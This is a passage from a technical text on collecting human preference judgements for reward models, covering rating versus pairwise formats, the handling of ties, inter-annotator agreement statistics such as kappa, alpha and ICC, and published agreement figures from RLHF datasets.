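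Ties also reduce the number of usable pairs that ratings produce. If 41% of pairs tie, rating four replies gives about 3.5 usable pairs out of six on average, barely more than the three from picking the best reply.

The headline figure of roughly 60% inconsistency greatly overstates the effect of the format, because different people worked in each format and ordinary disagreement between people is mixed in. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth annotator's choice matched the majority of the other three, counting half a match when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7%. Scored by the same rule, the ratings and choices in the table match 63.1% of the time. Answers from the two formats therefore match about as often as one person's answers match those of three others within a single format. The format probably still has some effect, since the merged answers of three people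 should be steadier than one person's.

GPT-3.5, which the researchers used as a second annotator, provides better evidence that format affects judgments. It judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, so differences between people can't explain its inconsistency. Its ratings and choices matched 42% of the time. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 38% of cases. GPT-4's ratings and choices matched in half of the comparisons.

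Mismatches were more common when the replies were close. When the human ratings and choices favored the same reply, the two replies' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 points when they favored opposite replies. The format can more easily influence which qualities an annotator notices when the differences are small. For example, one prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of conditions, and neither reply included a blank. Annotators who compared the replies mostly chose the longer one, and one called the other "kind of boring in comparison". Annotators who rated the replies separately checked each against the instructions, and gave the longer one a 2 and the shorter one a 4.

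The example makes it plausible that comparing replies draws annotators' attention to the differences between them, while rating draws attention to the task. But it doesn't show that this happens generally, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which annotators favour denser replies when rating and accurate replies when comparing.

### What the format does to the selected replies

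Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices. They used GPT-3.5's judgements because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies, and human annotators compared the picks with replies from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When annotators chose directly between replies, a random Alpaca reply won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. When annotators rated each reply separately, the model trained on choices no longer had an advantage. It improved on a random reply by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the model trained on ratings.

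The researchers conclude that an evaluation favours whichever model learned from the same format. The human results support only half of this, since a difference of 0.7 points is negligible with 553 instructions. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a smaller reward model, the pattern was clear in both directions:

| Best of 64, judged by GPT-3.5 | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
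| Win rate when rating separately | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Win rate when choosing directly | 43.9% | 47.3% |

The two reward models also used different training losses, which might have caused the pattern, so the researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained both models with the same loss. The model trained on ratings still did better when evaluated by ratings (46% to 42%) and worse when evaluated by direct choice (45% to 47.3%). The difference therefore comes at least partly from the judgements. Since GPT-3.5 supplied both the training judgements and the verdicts, each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's habits in one format. Even so, a team that uses choices for both training and evaluation should expect the result to favour its model.

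### Later tests

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) repeated the comparison with better data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The same annotators did both tasks in one sitting. They rated two replies on five-point scales, then gave a preference on a six-step scale from the first reply being "much better" to the second being "much better". After the team merged the annotators' answers and removed outliers, the preference correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

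This result is compatible with Bansal's because the two studies measured different things. Wang's annotators could see both replies while rating them, and someone who has just given A a 4 and B a 3 is unlikely to then prefer B. Bansal and colleagues also collected side-by-side ratings, which mismatched their ratings of each reply on its own in 58% of 500 pairs. The high correlation therefore shows that people can be consistent within one sitting, but not that they would give each reply the same rating if they saw it alone.

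In Wang's data, annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which confirms that ratings hide real differences. The two formats were about equally useful for training reward models. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 test pairs, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7. The preference model's score fell to 91.5 when its training left out the strength of each preference. Starting from the ratings model and then training on graded preferences gave 93.7, which suggests that each format contained information the other lacked.

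A study of Chinese paintings provides the cleanest comparison of how well people agree when they choose between pairs and when they give ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts, five for each type of painting, to judge 150 works in both formats. They turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how closely the five rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for pairwise choices in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

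Each expert made 612 comparisons per criterion but only 50 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgements. They used the comparisons to determine the order and the ratings on which experts agreed to fix the scale. Without those ratings as anchors, the average gap between scores computed from the comparisons by two different methods rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points on a five-point scale. An expert takes in a painting faster than a page of text, but comparisons of chat replies also leave the scale undetermined.

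Language models used as judges show a similar trade-off. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like replies sound in 47 languages, found that models scored replies more reliably when they saw both at once than when they scored each alone, even with graded examples to guide them. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparison can magnify unimportant differences, such as tone, and can produce cyclic preferences.

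### OpenAssistant's instructions and ranking screen

Annotators also need to know what "better" means. In OpenAssistant's ranking task, volunteers saw a thread with two or more replies to its last message and dragged the replies into order. Under the written guidelines, they were supposed to read every reply and rank it by how well it followed the project's rules, with factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They were supposed to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings, had formatting that made them hard to read, or buried the answer in needless detail. They were not supposed to consider their personal beliefs or the length of a reply.

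Under one rule, a reply that admits to not knowing the answer ranks below a correct reply but above a wrong one. Anthropic's reward model got this order wrong in the example about US presidential elections. Annotators can apply this rule only if they recognize the error. OpenAssistant told volunteers who labelled single replies to research the facts and skip any reply whose validity they couldn't determine, but the ranking rules contained neither instruction.

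The ranking screen also had an option to mark all the replies as factually incorrect. Kilcher and colleagues collected ratings of overall quality in a separate task, in which a volunteer saw one message with the thread above it, reported spam and rule violations, and scored the message on five-point scales such as quality, creativity, humour and politeness. At the published settings, volunteers applied the full set of labels to every assistant reply but to only about one in ten follow-ups from the user's side. The released dataset has 461,292 of these ratings, which show whether a reply with rank 0 is good.

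Under these instructions, a volunteer should rank a plain, accurate reply above a rambling, opinionated one, even if they personally enjoy the rambling one more. In the memory study, by contrast, participants said which answer they would prefer to receive. Reward models trained on these two kinds of judgement learn different targets, even if the annotation format is the same.

Instructions can also change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, contractors could still prefer a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. OpenAI's reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those later used to evaluate its assistants.

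### Nearly equal replies, uniformly bad replies, and the choice of format

Teams disagree about whether to allow a tie when two replies are almost equally good. OpenAI encouraged ties and dropped them from training. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA left out the option because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. But annotators disagreed about the near-ties, and in 22% of the pairs the merged preference rounded to zero. NVIDIA excluded these pairs from training as well.

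Forcing a choice makes most sense when several people judge each pair, because a split among them shows that the replies are close. A single annotator forced to choose between equally good replies picks almost at random, and the data don't show this. A tie option or a "slightly better" option avoids the problem. Allowing ties also helps in long rankings, where the order of the sixth and seventh best of nine replies is likely to be arbitrary.

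When every reply is bad, the comparison is still useful for training, but the top reply may later be mistaken for a good one. NVIDIA's annotators gave graded preferences, but could choose "neither response is valid" when both replies were so poor that picking a winner was pointless. The team discarded those answers. Glaese and colleagues let Sparrow's annotators report that all the candidates were low quality, and used those reports in training to push the replies' scores below zero, so that zero roughly separates low-quality replies from acceptable ones.

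Picking the best reply suits live conversations, where the annotator needs one reply to continue from and shouldn't have to stop for long. Full rankings are a better use of effort when annotators have to read four or more replies anyway. If there are only two candidates, recording the strength of the preference takes little extra effort and improved the reward model in NVIDIA's experiment.

Developers need ratings when they want to know whether a reply is good enough, for instance to filter examples that an assistant will imitate. Wang and colleagues note that their model trained on ratings mostly gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best model trained with preferences gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, and these have no such fixed meaning. For a conversation tree, it is sensible to rank the sibling replies and separately rate at least the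 top one.

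## Computing agreement on rankings and ratings

When several annotators judge the same replies, a team can measure how much they agree. Different statistics can give very different values for the same judgements, and the right one depends on whether the annotators ranked the replies, sorted them into categories or rated them.

### Rankings: pair agreement, tau and W

The three annotators in the earlier example ranked four sibling replies A B C D, B A C D and A C D B. Pair agreement is the share of reply pairs that two annotators order the same way. Annotators 1 and 2 disagree only about A and B, so they agree on five of the six pairs. Kendall's tau uses the same counts:

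tau = (pairs ordered the same way − pairs ordered oppositely) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's correlation, another common measure, is the Pearson correlation between the two annotators' rank positions, so it drops more when they place a reply further apart.

| Annotators | Same order | Pair agreement | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation |
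|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0 | −0.20 |
| Mean | 4 of 6 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Without ties, tau is twice the pair agreement minus one, so a mean agreement of 67% and a mean tau of 0.33 are the same result. The 67% looks better because two random orderings would already agree on half the pairs on average, and 67% is only a third of the way from 50% to 100%. Pair agreement is still useful because it is on the same scale as a reward model's accuracy, which is also a share of pairs.

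*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines raw agreement more strictly, as the share of items on which *all* annotators agree. In the example, they all agree on three of the six pairs, or 50%. Adding annotators can lower this share but never raise it.

Tau for a single set of siblings is very noisy. Between random rankings of four replies, it has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and with two replies it can only be 1 or −1. Teams therefore average over many sets and must decide how to weight them. If two annotators agree on the only pair in one set and on three of six pairs in another, their agreement is 75% when each set counts equally and 57% when each pair does.

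Kendall's W summarizes all the annotators at once. It starts by adding up each reply's rank positions, which gives totals of 4 for A, 7 for B, 8 for C and 11 for D. Identical rankings would have given totals of 3, 6, 9 and 12, while annotators with nothing in common would tend to produce totals near the average of 7.5. With S as the sum of the squared distances from that average, m annotators and n replies:

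W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here S is 25 and its maximum is 45, so W is 0.56. Random rankings give an average tau of zero but an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three annotators and 0.20 for five. Converting W to the mean Spearman correlation, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), allows comparison between panels of different sizes. The example converts to 0.33. The W of 0.795 that Zhao and colleagues found for five experts choosing between paintings converts to about 0.74.

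W works best when all annotators rank the same fairly long list. With two sibling replies and three annotators, W can only be 1 (all agree) or 0.11 (two against one), so pair agreement is a more natural measure for narrow trees like OpenAssistant's.

### Categories: Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa

Annotators also sort replies into categories, such as spam or not spam. If nearly everything belongs in one category, two people will agree often even if neither reads the replies. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

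kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if the annotators kept their overall answer frequencies but answered independently. It is the sum, over all categories, of the product of the two annotators' frequencies for that category.

*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) works through a case in which two people decided whether 15 papers belonged in a literature review. They agreed on ten, or 66.7%. One accepted four papers and the other nine, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is (4/15 × 9/15) + (11/15 × 6/15) = 0.453, and kappa is 0.39.

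Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. Observed agreement, P_o, is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement, P_e, is the sum of the squared category proportions in the pooled answers. Every item needs the same number of judgements, but different people can judge different items, which suits a volunteer project.

For the 15 papers, Fleiss' kappa is 0.32. Cohen's kappa is higher because the two people accepted papers at different rates, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises Cohen's kappa. If a project treats its annotators as interchangeable, Fleiss' kappa is a better choice, as is Krippendorff's alpha (explained below), which is 0.34 here. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators and unordered categories,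 but the two differ in this example.

Kappa can also mislead when applied to preferences. Suppose someone writes each of the six pairs in the running example in alphabetical order and records whether each annotator preferred the first or second reply. Annotator 1's ranking happens to be alphabetical, so annotator 1 always picks the first reply, while annotator 2 picks it five times out of six. Expected agreement is 5/6, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0 even though tau is 0.67. Counting each pair in both orders fixes this by making the two answers equally common, and kappa then equals tau.

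### How 97.75% agreement can give a kappa of zero

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built a benchmark of whether assistants know when to apply a remembered preference. Two annotators checked a sample of 400 situations from it. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable:

| | Annotator 2: yes | Annotator 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: yes | 391 | 6 | 397 |
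| Annotator 1: no | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 394 | 6 | 400 |

The two annotators agreed on 391 of the 400 items, or 97.75%. But two people who said yes this often would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa is −0.010.

The annotators weren't necessarily careless, since almost all the requests were probably fine and both annotators noticed that. But their nine objections were to nine different requests, so the data contain no evidence that they can recognize the same bad request. If all three of annotator 1's objections had been among annotator 2's six, agreement would have risen only to 99.25%, but kappa would have risen to 0.66.

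The same annotators also agreed 99.25% of the time on another question, whether the preference applied in a situation, and kappa was 0.985. The benchmark's design made "yes" and "no" about equally common for this question, so chance explained much less of the agreement. On a third question, both annotators answered "yes" all 400 times, so kappa is undefined because calculating it would require dividing zero by zero.

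Some researchers use alternatives that are less sensitive to rare categories. Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a PABAK of 0.853 for annotators who agreed 92.6% of the time. Gwet's AC1 makes chance agreement small when one answer dominates. For the PairPref question, PABAK would be 0.955 and AC1 about 0.98.

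*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends reporting raw agreement and AC1 alongside kappa. This is sensible, but AC1 can be high even when the annotators' objections are inconsistent. When the rare cases matter, it is clearer to report how often one annotator shared the other's objections. In this example, they never did. OpenAssistant's labels for spam and rule violations could raise the same problem. Preferences between sibling replies are less vulnerable because neither "first reply" nor "second reply" has to be rare.

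### Ratings: weighted kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

On a five-point scale, a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is, but ordinary kappa treats both mismatches alike. Weighted kappa penalizes larger differences more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the distance between the two ratings (linear weights) or by the square of that distance (quadratic weights). In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, two annotators labeled 270 answers as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed on 81.9% of the answers, and quadratic kappa was 0.801. Ordinary kappa would have been about 0.73 if the three labels had been equally common, so partial credit for adjacent labels probably accounts for some of the score.

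Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between annotators on the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole dataset. It works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. For ordered scales, *Rating Roulette* (2025) sets out Krippendorff's usual distance between two ratings c and k:

distance = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)²

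Each n is the number of times annotators used that point on the scale, and the sum runs from c to k. Two ratings are therefore far apart if many other ratings fall between them. The same paper applies this distance to preferences with ties, so "A" against "tie" counts as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B".

Software doesn't always use that definition. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) lists an ordinal distance that treats neighbouring points as equally spaced, so a paper that reports alpha should also specify the distance it used.

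The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats ratings as ordinary numbers:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance from disagreement)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several versions. ICC(1,1) is for data in which different replies were rated by different annotators. ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) assume that the same annotators rated every reply, but only ICC(2,1) counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Replacing the final 1 with k gives the reliability of the average of k annotators' ratings instead of a single annotator's. Hughes shows that Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances estimates the same quantity as ICC(1,1).

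The choice matters a lot when, for example, one annotator rates four replies 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter one rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.73 |
| ICC(2,1), strictness counts | 0.77 |
| ICC(3,1), strictness ignored | 1.00 |
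| Kendall's tau | 1.00 |

The annotators order the replies identically, so a reward model trained on pairs from either of them would learn the same preferences. Tau or ICC(3,1) suits that purpose. A team that keeps every reply rated 4 or higher would keep two using the first annotator's ratings and one using the second's, so it needs a statistic that accounts for differences in strictness.

Verbal labels for these values can also mislead. On a widely used scale, anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions, so an alpha of 0.65 can be labeled "substantial" and still fall below his minimum. James notes that some researchers consider any fixed threshold too rigid for subjective tasks.

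### Three ways to handle ties

If annotators can call a tie, a team can count it as a third answer, drop every pair in which either annotator chose it, or give half credit when only one did. The table of ratings against choices from Bansal and colleagues, shown in the previous section, contains many ties, so it is a good place to compare the three methods:

| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected agreement |
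|---|---|---|---|
| Third answer | 40.6% | 33% | 0.11 |
| Half credit | 63.1% | 56% | 0.16 |
| Dropped | 65.8% | 50% | 0.32 |

Half credit raises the agreement by more than 20 points but barely changes the corrected value, because it raises chance agreement almost as much. The corrected value for half credit equals linear weighted kappa with a tie as the middle category. Dropping ties measures how often two judgements favour the same reply when both favour one. This matches the usual training data but leaves out more than half of these comparisons.

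Annotators also differ in how often they call a tie. Among Zhao's experts, the rate ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Part of the lower agreement may be arithmetic, though, because a tie can't match a consensus that one reply is better.

Tau needs an adjustment for ties as well. If one annotator rates four replies 6, 5, 5 and 2 and another ranks them A B C D, five of the six pairs match and one is tied. Plain tau is 5/6, or 0.83. Tau-b instead divides 5 by the geometric mean of the numbers of pairs each annotator separated, √(5 × 6), which gives 0.91.

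Ties cause more trouble when a team first merges annotators' judgments into majority votes. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed about half the time, leaving no majority. When Jha treated every split as a tie, the crowd and the experts chose opposite winners in 2.5% of comparisons. When a rule settled splits in favour of the first reply, then the second, then a tie, they chose opposite winners in 29.8%.

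### Measuring before or after filtering

To avoid tie-breaking rules, Jha's main analysis kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these, or about 265 comparisons. The 2.5% figure describes the same comparisons as a share of the whole dataset.

Filtering usually raises measured agreement. In the running example, keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree gives 100% agreement by construction. Removing annotator 3 as an outlier raises the mean from 67% to 83%, even though annotator 3 may be the one who was right about B.

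Filtering on something other than the annotators' answers is less circular, but it still changes which comparisons the agreement rate covers. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, compares an automatic judge with people. They agreed in 46.7% of cases when the judge's scores differed by less than two points, and in 87.0% when the scores differed by more than ten. The higher rate covers only the easy cases. A team that removes spam or annotators who failed an attention check should report agreement before and after, along with how much it removed.

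### Agreement with whom?

Agreement also depends on what each annotator is compared with. In the running example, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, as annotator 1 does. The annotators match this majority on six, five and four of the six pairs, an average of 83%, compared with 67% agreement with each other.

The higher figure is mostly an artefact, because each annotator's own choice counts towards the majority. If three people chose at random, each would still match the majority 75% of the time, and 83% is again only a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

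Comparing an annotator with a majority of *other* people removes this problem, as when Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person with the majority of three. But the result still isn't interchangeable with agreement between individuals, because a majority contains less random error than one person. Suppose every annotator independently picks the truly better reply 80% of the time:

| Each annotator is compared with | Agreement |
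|---|---|
| One other annotator | 68% |
| The majority of three others | 74% |
| A perfect expert | 80% |
| A majority of three that includes the annotator | 84% |

The annotators are equally good in every row. The same effect can make a language model used as a judge look better than it is. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, compares such judges with the average of two experts' ratings. It warns that a model can agree with this average more than the experts agree with each other, without being better than either expert. A fair test would compare both the model and a held-out human with the same reference.

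Real experts are also an imperfect reference. They may catch factual errors that other annotators miss, but they may also have different priorities, such as precision over readability. Low agreement between crowdworkers and experts could come from either difference, and the agreement score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Resampling whole trees

An agreement figure needs a confidence interval, but the usual formulas for calculating one assume that every comparison is independent. Comparisons within a conversation tree are not independent, because all its sibling sets descend from one opening prompt and the same volunteer may rank several of them. If the prompt raises a contested political question, annotators may disagree at every turn below it, while a tree about simple arithmetic may produce agreement throughout.

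*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the standard correction. If n judgements in a group have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average is larger than for independent judgements by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Suppose two annotators each rank eight replies in 100 trees, which gives 28 pairs per tree, or 2,800 comparisons. If they agree on 67%, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about ±1.7 points. A correlation of 0.3 within trees multiplies the variance by 9.1 and widens the interval to about ±5.3 points. For OpenAssistant's nine-message layout, with only three sibling pairs, the factor would be 1.6. The paper found almost no such effect in data from Chatbot Arena, but users there rarely submit the same prompt twice, whereas trees are designed to collect many judgements under one prompt.

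In practice, it is easier to resample the trees than to estimate the correlation. This is a form of the bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Keep all the rankings from each tree together.
2. Draw trees at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset. Some trees will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recompute the agreement statistic, with the same rules for ties and filtering.
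4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Lu and colleagues used the same approach for PairPref, where each pair of situations shares a request. They resampled whole pairs 5,000 times and obtained an interval of 0.965 to 1.000 for the kappa of 0.985.

Confidence intervals for agreement can depend on how the data are resampled. In Hughes's simulations, a bootstrap that Krippendorff had recommended for alpha produced intervals that were far too narrow, and in one case nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time. Resampling whole items worked well in most settings. A later paper, *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022), found that a jackknife, which recomputes the statistic with one item left out at a time, gave much better intervals than the customary bootstrap. For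 conversation data, the item to leave out would be a whole tree.

Resampling trees shows how much measured agreement might change with different prompts, but not with different annotators. If 20 volunteers did most of the ranking, a different 20 might agree with each other more often or less often. A team can also resample annotators if it recorded who made each judgement.

### How averaging improves reliability

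Individual annotators can agree poorly and still produce a reliable average, because their random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one annotator's ratings, the reliability of an average of k annotators is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the definition of the intraclass correlation. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the variance between replies unchanged but divides the variance from disagreement by k. R is also the expected correlation between this average and the average of ratings from k new annotators.

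| Annotators averaged | r = 0.20 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

If rank positions count as ratings, the middle column fits the running example, where their mean Spearman correlation is 0.33. The average of the three annotators' positions would have a reliability of 0.60, and reaching 0.80 would take eight annotators. Kendall's tau and pair agreement can't be used in this formula because they are not ratios of variances. One set of four replies is far too little data to estimate r, so a real project would use many sets.

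Confusing r, the reliability of a single rating, with R, the reliability of a panel's average, can make the same ratings look poor or excellent. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.443 for a panel's ratings, below Krippendorff's minimum, and an ICC(3,k) of 0.888, which it calls excellent. The alpha describes single ratings, and the ICC(3,k) describes the panel's average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the panel would need about ten people for averaging alone to explain the difference, but ICC(3,k) also ignores differences in raters' strictness, which can make it higher.

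The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If most of them skip fact-checking and prefer a confident wrong answer, adding more people makes the average more repeatable but no more accurate. James makes a similar point about agreement in general, and notes that tight deadlines can increase agreement by pushing annotators towards superficial judgements. Averaging also hides an even split between annotators with firm opposing preferences, because the two replies look equally good however large the panel is.

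## How much annotators have agreed, and why the figures differ

Two people who independently choose the better of two assistant replies typically agree about 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some teams report much higher agreement, largely because they measured it after removing the judgments that disagreed most.

### The published figures

The best-known figures describe replies from models far weaker than today's. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), while a held-out group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, they cite 73% agreement between researchers who compared summaries in 2020. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues checked about 320 comparisons and found only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its annotators.

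*Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (Li, Alshomary and Muresan, 2024) measured agreement on full rankings of sibling replies. Three freelancers ranked three possible next replies at each of 104 points in conversations where an expert explains a topic to a college student. One reply came from the expert and two from GPT-4, and ties were not allowed. Kendall's tau was 0.167 overall, so two annotators ordered about 58% of reply pairs the same way. One pair of annotators reached 0.42. If the overall figure is an average, the other two pairs of annotators averaged about 0.04, barely better than chance.

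More recent figures are similar. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four possible answers for each sample. All three agreed on 39% of the samples and all three differed on 8%, which works out to 57% agreement between any two annotators. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports an average alpha of 0.436 for ratings of 2,235 system turns in conversations with recommender systems, up from 0.327 in an older dataset.

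The highest figures come from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) describes ratings of about 10,000 pairs of replies, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with 40,476 graded preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recalculates agreement on HelpSteer2 with every annotation kept, and also measures it on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair.

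| Year | Data and format | Who was compared | Agreement | Ties and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Summaries, choice of two | Researchers | 73% | Not given |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, ranking | Training annotators | 72.6% | Ties allowed |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, ranking | Held-out annotators | 77.3% | Ties allowed |
| 2022 | HH-RLHF, choice of two | Researchers with annotators | About 63% | Weakest preferences removed |
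| 2024 | Explanations, ranking of three | Three annotators | Tau 0.17 | No ties allowed |
| 2024 | MultiPref, graded preference | Four annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.27 | Ties kept |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2, difference between two ratings | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.39 | All annotations kept |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2, helpfulness rating | Three to five per reply | Weighted kappa 0.47, then 0.79 | Before and after filtering |
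| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference, graded preference | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.88 | No tie option, outliers removed |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3, graded preference | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.89 | No tie option, outliers removed |
| 2026 | Research reports, choice of two | Three experts per pair | 71.4%, kappa 0.43 | Not given |
| 2026 | SocialArena, four possible answers | Three annotators | 57% | Not given |
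| 2026 | Recommender dialogues, ratings | Three or more per turn | Alpha 0.44 | Extra annotators settled ties |

When annotators choose between two replies and each position wins about equally often, kappa is twice the agreement minus one. The research reports fit this rule exactly, since 71.4% converts to 0.428, the Fleiss' kappa that the researchers measured. The same conversion puts Anthropic's 63% at 0.26 and the two InstructGPT groups at 0.45 and 0.55, if ties are ignored. On this rough common scale, everything in the table except NVIDIA's filtered figures lies between about 0.17 and 0.55. (The 62.7% from Bansal and colleagues gives half credit for ties, so it doesn't convert this way.)

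The 2026 experts agreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors did in 2022. The replies, the annotators and the length of the texts have all changed since then, so similar agreement doesn't mean the task is as hard as it was.

### The missing figure for OpenAssistant

The OpenAssistant paper and its appendices report no agreement coefficient for the volunteers' rankings, and nobody seems to have published one since. The paper describes releasing a single merged rank for each reply, which isn't enough to calculate a coefficient.

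If three volunteers rank two replies, A and B, the merged ranking puts A first whether all three prefer A or only two do. Pair agreement is 100% if all three prefer A, but 33% if only two do, because only one of the three pairs of volunteers agrees. For sets of two replies, the merged ranks are therefore compatible with any average between 33% and 100%. Estimating the actual agreement would require the individual rankings.

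The agreement figure is also hard to guess from what is known about the project. The volunteers passed no screening test, which might lower agreement. But different people wrote most sibling replies, so one was probably often much better than another, which would raise agreement. The volunteers may also have shared tastes, since 89.1% of the 270 who answered a survey identified as male and the median age was 26. A few heavy contributors did much of the work, so an overall figure might mostly describe them.

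### How OpenAI and Anthropic selected annotators

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose contractors partly by how closely they agreed with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies, and the researchers compared the answers with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each test. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. They then named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The researchers gave the people they hired detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

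Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected annotators for their writing rather than their agreement, guessing that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges. Writing was also easier to spot-check than judgement. They started with the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

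OpenAI's screening may not explain the gap between 63% and 72.6%, since the held-out contractors came from the same vendors, took no screening test, and agreed even more often than the screened ones. They may have agreed more because their pairs were easier. They evaluated finished models, so they often compared replies from different models, while many of the training comparisons were between samples from the same model.

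A 75% cutoff is also less demanding than it sounds. If two people each match the researchers on 75% of pairs and make independent mistakes, they match each other on only 62.5%. Each would have to match a common standard on about 84% of pairs for them to agree 72.6% of the time. So either most contractors did much better than the cutoff, or they shared habits that the researchers didn't.

Anthropic's figure also measures agreement between annotators and researchers rather than among annotators. The researchers may have checked facts more carefully. Bai and colleagues note that annotators often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Each annotator had also written the user's side of the conversation and knew what they wanted from it, while a researcher reading it later had to infer this.

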